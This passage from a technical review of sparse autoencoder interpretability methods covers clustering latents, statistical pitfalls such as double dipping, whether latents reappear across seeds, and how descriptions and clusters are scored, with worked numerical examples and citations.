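In the fourth row, $g$ never fires without $h$, but the NMI is low because $h$ is ten times as common. NMI therefore tends to link latents of similar frequency, and can separate a narrow latent from a broader one that always fires with it. In the last row, the two latents never fire together, yet their NMI is 1 because whether one fires determines whether the other does. This problem mainly affects common latents. Two latents that each fire on 100 documents, but never together, have an NMI of only 0.03. *ISBC* (2026), which clusters on-off units derived from several text-embedding models, avoids the problem by keeping only positive associations before applying Leiden.

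The length of each sample also affects which latents appear related. If each sample is a whole document, latents for olive oil and oven temperatures can count as firing together even though they respond to different words. Unrelated latents can also look associated because both are more likely to fire somewhere in a long document.

Researchers can use correlation in place of NMI, but they still have to choose a cutoff. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) studied 384 latents across 106,360 driving scenes. It excluded latents that fired on fewer than 0.5 per cent or more than 50 per cent of scenes, and linked the remaining 258 when their activations correlated strongly enough. The main analysis used a cutoff of 0.35. Lowering it to 0.20 merged 238 latents into one cluster. The 50 scenes that most activated this cluster all had the same driving intent, so looking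 only at those scenes would not have revealed the merging.

A cluster of latents that fire together may also contain copies of a single feature. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked latents from SAEs on different layers. Some of the resulting clusters contained latents with related meanings, but others contained the same feature, passed unchanged from one layer to the next.

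### Descriptions

A language model can also do the grouping. The researcher gives it information about each latent and tells it to place every latent in one of $n$ groups. This takes meaning into account, including relationships that neither direction nor co-firing would reveal, but errors in the descriptions carry over into the groups. A model that saw only the descriptions of the 11 cooking latents would probably separate the two "punctuation" latents from the rest. The model also has to assign a group to any latent that belongs with none of the others, and it has to return $n$ groups even if the latents fall naturally into two.

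Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compared a language model with more mechanical methods of grouping latents. They worked with circuits, which are sets of latents that together help to produce a particular output, and had each method sort 50 latents into five groups. Their own method represents a latent by the activations on which it fires most strongly, and measures the distance between two latents by how far one set of activations would have to move to coincide with the other. To score a grouping, they used a language model again, this time to describe half of each group and then try to pick out the other half from among latents of other groups.

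| How latents were compared | Score in Gemma 2 | Score in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between sets of activations | 0.605 | 0.688 |
| Language model | 0.582 | 0.654 |
| Straight-line distance between decoder directions | 0.549 | 0.557 |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | 0.519 | 0.690 |

The language model was competitive but never best. It also failed to scale, since circuits of 200 latents did not fit into its context window. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents would need some other method to divide them up first. The two measures based on decoder directions use the same vectors, but their ranking reversed between GPT-2 and Gemma 2. A researcher who settled on one of them after testing it on GPT-2 would have made a poor choice for Gemma 2.

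### Inputs

In the approaches above, a cluster is a set of latents. FeatureFinder clusters prompts instead, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does the same with texts. It reduces each text to the set of latents that fire on it, and compares two such sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If 40 latents fire on one text, 50 on another, and 30 on both, the union contains 60 latents and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Spectral clustering then uses these similarities to group the texts. A researcher can first keep only the latents relevant to the question, such as those about tone, so that the clusters differ in tone and not in topic. Ordinary text embeddings failed to produce similar groupings because they mainly reflected content. However, the choice of latents largely determines what kinds of clusters can appear.

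That study checks its clusters by giving a language model only their descriptions and asking it to sort the texts again. The score is the share of texts that the model puts back in their original cluster. A high score shows that the clusters can be described in words, but not that the boundaries between them are natural. Texts sorted by length into "short", "medium" and "long" could also score well, even though the cutoffs are arbitrary.

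*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) groups snippets by the sets of latents active on their tokens. Raising the similarity threshold gives smaller clusters of more closely related snippets. Both small and large clusters may be useful to someone exploring a collection, so there may be no single correct threshold.

A small enough SAE can also do the clustering itself. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used this approach on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They averaged the activations over each sentence of reasoning and trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents on these averages. With so few latents, each one cannot represent a narrow topic, so they tend to represent broad functions such as checking a result or backtracking. Each latent serves as a category, and a sentence's most active latent gives its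 main category. Unlike k-means, the SAE lets a sentence belong to several categories.

The number of latents is then the number of categories, and researchers have to choose it. Venhoff and colleagues tried ten sizes at each of six layers in nine models. They used a language model to judge whether the categories were easy to apply, covered the sentences well, and differed from one another. The combined score kept rising with size, but gains slowed at around 10 to 20 categories, and the final choices ranged from 5 to 15. These choices are a sensible compromise, but the gradual rise in the score gives little reason to think that any one of them is the true number of ways a model reasons.

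*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) used the same data to compare adding latents to an SAE with adding clusters in k-means. Larger SAEs kept a similar number of common latents and added rarer ones, whereas k-means replaced large clusters with smaller ones. A broad category is therefore more likely to disappear when a researcher adds clusters than when they add latents.

### Clusters in data without groups

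K-means and spectral clustering return as many clusters as the researcher requests, even when the data contain no distinct groups. If the requested number is wrong, they may split a real group. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) gives an example with two true groups, in which k-means with three clusters splits one of them. The 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 are therefore no evidence that its latents fall into 1,000 families. Levinson ran his method with both 512 and 768 clusters, which makes it possible to see which results depend on the number of clusters.

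An absolute cutoff gives more protection against grouping unrelated latents. Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large almost never have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The cutoff of 0.5 would therefore leave random latents unlinked, so the Mistral clusters reflect real similarity, although that similarity may come only from a shared word. HDBSCAN can also leave latents unassigned, so its high share of noise is partly an advantage.

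Keeping the top 1 per cent of pairs gives no such protection, because with about 65,000 latents it keeps some 21 million links however weak they are. Leiden chooses the number of clusters itself, but it has a resolution setting that favours larger or smaller ones. In *ISBC*, some broad patterns persisted when this setting changed, but the cluster boundaries moved.

### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

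After inputs are clustered, an ordinary significance test gives the wrong answer about which latents differ between the clusters, because the algorithm has already formed the clusters to be different. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this practice "double dipping" and illustrates it with two clusters cut from a single normal distribution.

The effect can be very large. Suppose one measurement on 1,000 texts follows a normal distribution and contains no groups. Splitting the texts into two clusters on this measurement puts the boundary near the mean. The upper cluster then averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean and the lower cluster 0.80 below, a difference of 1.60. The standard deviation within each cluster is about 0.60 of the original, so Cohen's $d$ is about 2.6, far above FeatureFinder's minimum of 0.3. A t-test gives a t-statistic of about 42, and anything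 above 2 would normally count as significant.

Data splitting, in which the researcher forms clusters from one half of the texts and tests them on the other, does not solve the problem. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) point out in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that it persists even with two independent data sets. The second half has no cluster labels, so the researcher has to assign them using the rule from the first half. In the example, that rule puts texts above the mean in one cluster and texts below it in the other, which produces the same difference of 1.60.

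Selective inference changes the calculation of the p-value instead. An ordinary p-value asks how often a difference this large would arise by chance between two groups fixed in advance. A selective p-value considers only the data sets on which the algorithm would have formed the same clusters:

$$p = \Pr\left(\text{difference} \ge \text{observed} \;\middle|\; \text{same clusters formed, no true difference}\right)$$

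When the algorithm splits a single cloud of points in two, a difference of 1.60 is typical, so the selective p-value is usually not significant. Gao and colleagues derived a selective test for agglomerative clustering, and Chen and Witten (2022) derived one for k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) covers testing one variable at a time, which is the closest case to testing one latent.

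These tests are hard to apply to SAEs without modification. They assume normally distributed data, but a latent's activation is exactly zero on most inputs. They also cover particular algorithms, and those mentioned above do not include Leiden on a neighbour graph. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* shows that researchers who must estimate how the variables vary together face a trade-off between controlling false positives and detecting real differences.

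Data splitting works better for clusters of latents. A researcher can cluster latents by how they fire on one half of the documents, then check whether the latents in each cluster also fire together on the other half. The cluster assignments can stay fixed because the second half provides new measurements of the same latents. Splitting does not help with clusters of decoder directions, because a trained SAE's decoder directions are the same for every document. Testing those clusters requires training another SAE.

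Another solution is to test something that the clustering could not have used. Bhalla and colleagues grouped about 247,000 pairs of responses into 512 clusters using the sum of the two responses' latent activity. They then tested whether latents fired more on the preferred response than on the rejected one. Swapping the two responses would leave the clusters unchanged but reverse the result of the test. So if the preference labels were random, they would also be random within each cluster, and the clustering would not create a false difference.

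They also split the data in half and kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves. This filter is weak on its own, because a true effect of zero has about an even chance of passing. Ranking the remaining effects by the smaller of their values in the two halves is stricter. The best evidence came from training a model on the preference data and comparing its responses before and after training. The predicted changes in the clusters of latents closely matched the observed ones ($R^2 = 0.9$). This supports using the clusters to predict what a model will learn, though clusters with somewhat different boundaries might have predicted it equally well.

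## What does it show when a candidate reappears under resampling?

A cluster or latent from one analysis may be an accident of the texts collected or of the random seed that set the SAE's starting weights. Resampling checks for this by changing one of these and repeating the analysis. Researchers call a candidate "stable" if it reappears, but they use the word for two different procedures. They either redraw the data and cluster again, or retrain the SAE from a new seed, usually on the same data.

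### Redrawing the data and clustering again

The bootstrap simulates a fresh sample by drawing from the existing one with replacement. Some inputs appear several times and others not at all, so a typical draw contains about 63 per cent of the original inputs. The following procedure scores each cluster separately.

1. Cluster the $n$ inputs once and keep the result.
2. Draw $n$ inputs with replacement and cluster them with the same settings.
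3. Take an original cluster, ignore any members missing from the new draw, and find the new cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and average the similarities.

For an original cluster $C$ and $B$ draws, the score is

$$\gamma(C) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \max_{i}\, J\left(C \cap S_b,\; C_i^{(b)}\right)$$

where $S_b$ is the set of inputs in draw $b$ and $C_1^{(b)}, C_2^{(b)}, \dots$ are the clusters that the algorithm finds in it. Suppose a cluster has 60 texts and 38 of them appear in a draw. If the most similar new cluster contains 42 texts, including 32 of the 38, the union has 48 texts and the similarity is 32/48, or 0.67.

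von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews a related practice, in which researchers compare whole clusterings to decide how many clusters to use. Some take subsamples without replacement, and others add noise to the data. All of these methods involve a trade-off. If the data change too little, the algorithm returns the same clusters whatever they are worth, and if the data change too much, the real structure disappears. Instability also tends to rise with the number of clusters even when the data contain no groups, so a raw score for ten clusters is not comparable with one for a thousand.

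A high score shows that the algorithm reliably makes the same division, but not that there is a gap between the clusters. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly over a rectangle 4 units long and 1 unit high, and k-means is used to divide them into two clusters by minimising the mean squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. Cutting across the middle leaves two pieces of 2 by 1, with a mean squared distance of $(2^2 + 1^2)/12 \approx 0.42$. Cutting lengthwise leaves two pieces of 4 by 0.5 and gives $(4^2 + 0.5^2)/12 \approx 1.35$. K-means therefore cuts across the middle every time. The cut typically moves by about 1 per cent of the rectangle's length from one draw to the next, so both halves score about 0.985 and look almost perfectly stable, even though the points are as dense at the boundary as anywhere else.

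K-means can split a square equally well into left and right halves or top and bottom halves, so small differences between draws decide which split it makes. A left half and a top half have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/3, so the stability score falls. The rectangle scores higher only because it has a single best division, since both shapes contain the same number of groups.

Von Luxburg gives the general result for an idealised k-means that always finds the best division. If there is only one best division, the clusters become perfectly stable as the sample grows, whether or not the number of clusters is right. If several divisions are equally good, the clusters are unstable. Real data are rarely symmetrical enough to produce exact ties, so with enough data idealised k-means would be stable for any number of clusters. She calls this interpretation "distressing", but notes that it depends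 on the idealisation. Real k-means starts from random centres and can settle on a division that is not the best. When it has to find three clusters in data with two well-separated groups, the starting centres determine which group it splits, so the instability does show that three is too many.

This makes instability more informative than stability. Von Luxburg concludes that, when the data has well-separated groups, clustering tends to be unstable with too many clusters and stable with the right number or too few. A stable cluster may therefore combine several real groups. The rectangle also remains a problem for real k-means, because almost any pair of starting centres leads to the same cut.

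Researchers can guard against such cases by running the same procedure on data without groups. For texts described by their latents, they could shuffle each latent's activations across the texts, which preserves how often the latent fires but breaks its connection with the others. If the shuffled data give equally stable clusters, stability is not evidence of groups. Shuffling the coordinates of the points in the rectangle would expose the problem, because it produces another evenly filled rectangle. Von Luxburg warns that in her experience this sort of correction often has no effect, though she had not studied it thoroughly.

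### Retraining the SAE

Two SAEs trained from different seeds list their latents in unrelated orders, so comparing them requires working out which latents correspond. The usual method compares decoder directions by cosine similarity and counts a pair as a match if the similarity is at least 0.7. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second, even if that latent already has a match. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

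The two methods can disagree when one SAE contains near-duplicate latents. In this example, the first SAE has latents A1 and A2, and the second has B1 and B2.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both pass. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes total similarity, so it selects the matching that totals 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30 over the one that totals 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10. A1 then fails with a similarity of 0.50, although the second SAE contains a latent almost identical to it.

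A similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart.

### How many latents come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same tokens in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched latents one-to-one across SAEs, once by decoder direction and once by encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity above 0.7 in each case. The shared fraction was 42 per cent for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3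 8B.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they compared more SAEs and seemed to level off above zero, so some latents might never have a counterpart.

These percentages depend heavily on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with more latents or a larger $K$ and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. The 30 per cent figure therefore describes one kind of large SAE and should not be applied to all SAEs.

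Very small SAEs can be much more consistent. Venhoff and colleagues used SAEs to sort sentences of reasoning into categories, and retrained one with 15 latents from five seeds. Across the ten possible pairs of runs, one-to-one matching with a similarity threshold of 0.7 paired 93.3 per cent of latents on average, or 14 of the 15, and the mean similarity was 0.886. They conclude that the categories come mainly from the geometry of the activations and depend little on the seed. This is fair for the one model and size they tested, but as with the rectangle, training may reliably find the same 15 directions even if reasoning does not have 15 natural kinds.

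Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent came back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $K = 64$. For every latent $i$ in one SAE, they counted the number $X_i$ of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match at 0.7, using many-to-one matching, and estimated its chance of reappearing as

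$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same matches, so near-duplicates like those in the example above had little effect.

A single retraining is not enough to estimate how often a latent reappears. A latent that reappears in half of all runs has an even chance of reappearing in any one retraining. With two retrainings, it has a one-in-four chance of reappearing in both and the same chance of reappearing in neither, so it can easily look perfectly stable or completely unstable.

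### What the unstable latents are like

On average, unstable latents in the GPT-2 study fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues removed a set of stable latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower frequency. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. Four times 0.18 is more than 0.44, so the unstable group probably fired at least as often in total, and frequency alone does not explain the result.

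A language model's descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. Unstable latents more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and stable ones to grammatical roles or meanings.

It would be easy to conclude that unstable latents are noise. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many of them instead describe a shared region of the activation space in different ways. Suppose three latents in one SAE point along three perpendicular axes. Another SAE might have latents with these directions, written in the same coordinates:

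$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

These directions are also perpendicular to one another, and they span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between any latent in the first SAE and any in the second is 2/3, so no latents match at 0.7 even though the subspace has reappeared.

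To look for this in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the decoder directions for stable and unstable latents separately. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over. It was 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions for unstable latents and about 80 per cent for stable ones. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well.

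This evidence needs care because 60 per cent of 768 dimensions is about 460, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of any set of directions. Better evidence is that a subspace taken from one SAE described a second SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the second SAE's own subspace did. Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which 20 features lay in a single plane, and SAEs recovered the plane but rarely the same directions within it. Rotation can therefore produce the pattern seen in GPT-2, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent there.

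In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in crowded parts of the space came back more often when SAEs were trained from different seeds. They had expected these latents to come back less often, which might also be expected if rotation were the main cause of instability, since training would have more ways to arrange them. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m from three seeds, and measured crowding as a latent's mean cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They then used AUROC to test how well crowding separated latents that matched in both other SAEs from those that matched in neither. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, and guessing would give 0.5. Crowding reached 0.816, while how often a latent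 fires reached 0.610. A classifier that used six statistics, including these two, reached 0.869.

A latent with many close neighbours has more chances of a match, so some matches could be coincidental. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing the activations of matched latents. The median correlation was 0.90, while a latent's activations had almost no correlation with those of its second-best match, so the matches were real counterparts rather than arbitrary neighbours.

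This result makes rotation less plausible as an explanation for most instability, but it does not contradict the evidence about subspaces, because about 1,600 unstable latents can share a 460-dimensional subspace without any of them having close neighbours. Crowding can also give a quick first estimate of stability when retraining would take too much compute, though the classifier must first learn from some SAEs that researchers have already compared across seeds. The classifier transferred well from Pythia-70m to larger Pythia models, and less well to GPT-2.

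### Good benchmark scores with different latents

Researchers often judge an SAE by its reconstruction error or its benchmark score, but neither measures whether its latents would reappear under resampling. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million, using SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. The smaller runs were close to the largest on reconstruction, with a modest gap at 5 million tokens and very little at 25 million. Several other scores were also similar, and some were better with less data.

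The latents themselves were much less similar. The next table gives results for Gemma 2, using the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. "Same partner" means the decoder and encoder matchings paired a latent with the same counterpart, however similar the two latents were.

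| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

A pairing between two latents is weak evidence that they share a meaning. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, one latent was for words about cancer and other diseases, and the other was for mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents fired on comparative words such as those that come before "than".

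The experiment did not test the effect of the seed. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same latent number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights. If they did, changing the seed as well would probably have lowered the figures further. Ghosh and colleagues also do not compare two full runs of 500 million tokens, so the highest achievable match is unknown. Despite both problems, the main conclusion still holds that a good benchmark score does not mean another training run would find the same latents.

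### Does stable mean real?

There is good evidence that stability depends on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Latents from the random model could still score highly on how well their automatic descriptions predicted their activations, so checking stability catches a failure that these scores can miss.

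But retraining only tests the influence of whatever changes between runs. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same tokens in the same order. Lim and colleagues say the shared order probably makes latents easier to match. If the training texts contain thousands of copies of one website's footer, every SAE trained on them may learn a latent for it, and that latent will look stable even though it might not appear in an SAE trained on other texts. Training each SAE on different documents, as well as from a different seed, would be a harder test.

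Separately trained SAEs may still share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another team match latents across the layers of Gemma 2.

All the runs also share a training objective, which can produce the same distortion each time. For example, an SAE may have one latent for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". The first may not activate on "lion" because the second already covers it, which reduces the number of active latents. If this saving is available in every run, the first latent may reappear each time with the same gap, and describing it as "words beginning with L" would be wrong about "lion" in every SAE.

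### Does unstable mean spurious?

A latent may fail to reappear because its pattern is rare. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and there may be more rare patterns than it can represent. If there are 10,000 equally useful patterns and the SAE has room for only 5,000, each will appear in about half of all runs, even if all of them are real. This fits the fact that unstable latents tend to fire rarely, though Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched latents fire more often than some fully matched ones.

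They also found that some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model was right 86.5 per cent of the time about whether a text activated the latent. The latent's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments inside words, often in other languages. Stable latents scored better on average, but discarding every unstable latent would have removed this one. The same rule would have removed the four zinc latents in Boltz-1.

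More runs help to separate rare patterns from accidents. A latent that reappears in 20 per cent of runs has an 89 per cent chance of reappearing at least once in ten. Random directions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so even one or two matches are good evidence that the latent is more than a random direction, although the shared data may still explain the matches.

A latent's subspace may reappear in a second SAE even if the latent itself does not. This matters most for clusters of decoder directions, such as the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. The second SAE's latents could lie at different points on the same circle, so some would not match individually. It is better to test whether the second SAE contains a cluster that lies in the same plane. The subspace being compared has to be small, because thousands of latents together span the model's whole activation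 space, and some combination of them could reproduce any direction.

### Training SAEs that are more stable

Choosing a different type of SAE can give more stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own firing threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several values of $K$.

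| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the more stable SAEs generally reconstruct the activations less accurately. However, JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 both explained 90.2 per cent of the variance, while 60 per cent of JumpReLU's latents were stable compared with 50 per cent of TopK's. Longer training also improves stability, but the unstable share of latents in the TopK SAE levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

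Another option is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This is a good way to collect repeatable latents, but it does not make training repeatable, and it leaves out rare patterns that appear in only a few runs.

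Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) changed the SAE itself in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. One change lets latents take negative values, so an SAE no longer needs two latents for opposite directions. They report that their versions are more stable than standard TopK SAEs and reconstruct activations better.

They also prove that stable decoder directions do not guarantee stable activations. For some sets of directions, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while using different latents for the same input. For example, suppose two SAEs both have latents with directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, and a third whose direction lies exactly halfway between them. One encoder could represent $\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2$ by activating the first two latents, and the other by activating only the third. Every decoder direction would match, but a description of when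 the third latent fires would be right for one SAE and wrong for the other. A full test of recurrence therefore has to compare activations as well as directions, as Lim and colleagues did.

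## What can be checked without labelled categories?

A latent can reappear in every training run and still fire on a pattern that nobody can recognise. To test whether the pattern is recognisable, a person or a language model tries to predict which texts activate the latent. The latent's own activations show which predictions are right, so the test doesn't need labelled categories such as "zinc-binding site". Researchers can run this test on thousands of latents, and they often average the scores to judge a whole SAE.

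### Scoring a description

The usual approach starts from a written description of the latent. Simon and Zou's correlation of 0.72 came from a version of the original method, called simulation, in which a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will activate. Doing this for every token is expensive, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes cheaper tests, including these two:

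- In detection, the language model reads the description and a set of texts, and decides which texts activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, each text has some highlighted tokens, and the language model decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

Suppose a latent fires on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, but its description is just "the word 'bank'". The description would do well at fuzzing, because the highlighted word is enough to identify a match. It would do worse at detection if the test included texts about money, where "bank" appears but the latent does not fire. Comparing the two scores can reveal that a description names the right token but misses the context.

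Test sets often contain equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, which makes a description look more precise than it is. Suppose a judge using the description accepts 90 per cent of activating texts and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the others. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 90 per cent. But if the latent fires on one text in 1,000, a million ordinary texts contain 1,000 that activate it and 999,000 that do not. The judge accepts 900 of the activating texts and 99,900 of the others, so fewer than one in 100 accepted texts activates the latent.

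A score may be low because the description is poor, the latent has no pattern, or the pattern lies in what the model does next. The same paper describes a latent in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words about reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025) test a latent without describing it in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Their judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent about equally strongly, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. The score is the share of trials in which the judge picks the intruder, and guessing would give 20 per cent.

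The researchers tested 56 latents from SAEs on SmolLM2, a small language model, and served as the human judges. Their accuracy averaged 65 per cent, and 78 per cent on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent and one in seven below 30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.85), though it usually scored them lower. Llama 3.1 8B, a weak judge, averaged only 27 per cent, which would make most of the same latents look meaningless.

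More trials also make a pass mark harder to reach by guessing. Someone who guesses has a 12 per cent chance of getting at least 40 per cent right in ten trials, but a chance below one in 1,000 in 50 trials. The pass mark of 0.5 that Jedryszek and Crook set for Boltz-1 is about as hard to reach by guessing as 40 per cent in 50 trials, since each latent had at least 24 trials.

In a variant of the test, Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activated the latent, four from one part of its activation range and one from another. If strong and weak activations had the same meaning, the judge could only guess which text was the odd one out, and would be right in about 20 per cent of trials. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found a very weak activation among four very strong ones in 51 per cent of trials. A description based on a latent's strongest activations may therefore be wrong about its weaker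 ones.

A high intruder score means that the activating texts share something visible that other texts lack, which can be as simple as a word. A latent that fires on every occurrence of "papers" would pass easily, and so would one that fires on only a tenth of the occurrences, because the judge never sees the ones it misses.

### Writing new texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these misses. They define a latent's sensitivity as the share of fitting texts on which it fires, and estimate it in three steps.

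1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the latent.
2. Have a language model write ten new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE, and count how many activate the latent.

The language model writes new texts from the examples alone, without a description. In early trials, adding a description made the texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

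Tian and colleagues applied this to 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2. Most scored well, but of the 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of them had 0.2 or less. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, so some of the 82 may have scored low through bad luck. A latent that really fires on 70 per cent of the texts that fit its description has a 15 per cent chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is under 0.2 per cent, so bad luck cannot explain most of the 23.

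A latent's description can score highly even if the latent fails to fire on most texts that fit it, because the non-activating texts in a description test are usually chosen at random. Suppose a latent fires on a tenth of the texts that mention watermelons. Random texts rarely mention watermelons, so the test would contain almost none of the latent's misses, and the description "watermelons" would get a nearly perfect score.

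The new texts might also have failed because they did not fit the pattern. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human judges examples for a latent alongside one more text, without revealing where that text came from. The judges rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. The misses therefore seem to come from the latents rather than the texts. However, the results may not apply to the 79 per cent of latents sampled from this SAE that the study excluded, either because they fired too rarely or because they stopped firing when their texts were shortened.

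Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. One possible cause is that a narrower latent sometimes fires in place of a broader one, as the "lion" latent did in the earlier example.

### Checking clusters

For clusters, the silhouette score uses only distances. For each item $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b_i$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

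$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

An item with $a_i = 2$ and $b_i = 5$ scores 0.6. The score is near 1 for an item deep inside a compact, isolated cluster, about 0 for one on a boundary, and negative for one closer to another cluster than to its own. The clustering's score is the average over all items.

This average favours compact, round clusters. For example, if points are packed evenly along two parallel lines, each 10 units long and 1 unit apart, the obvious clusters are the two lines. Their average silhouette is below 0.1, because each point is, on average, almost as close to the points on the other line as to those on its own. Grouping the two left halves together and the two right halves together scores about 0.6. A single unbroken line cut in half also scores about 0.6, so a high score does not require a gap between the clusters.

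Clusters of latents can easily have such shapes. The weekdays, for example, form a circle. The bias may also help explain why k-means had the highest silhouette score in FeatureFinder's language test even though its clusters matched the labels poorly.
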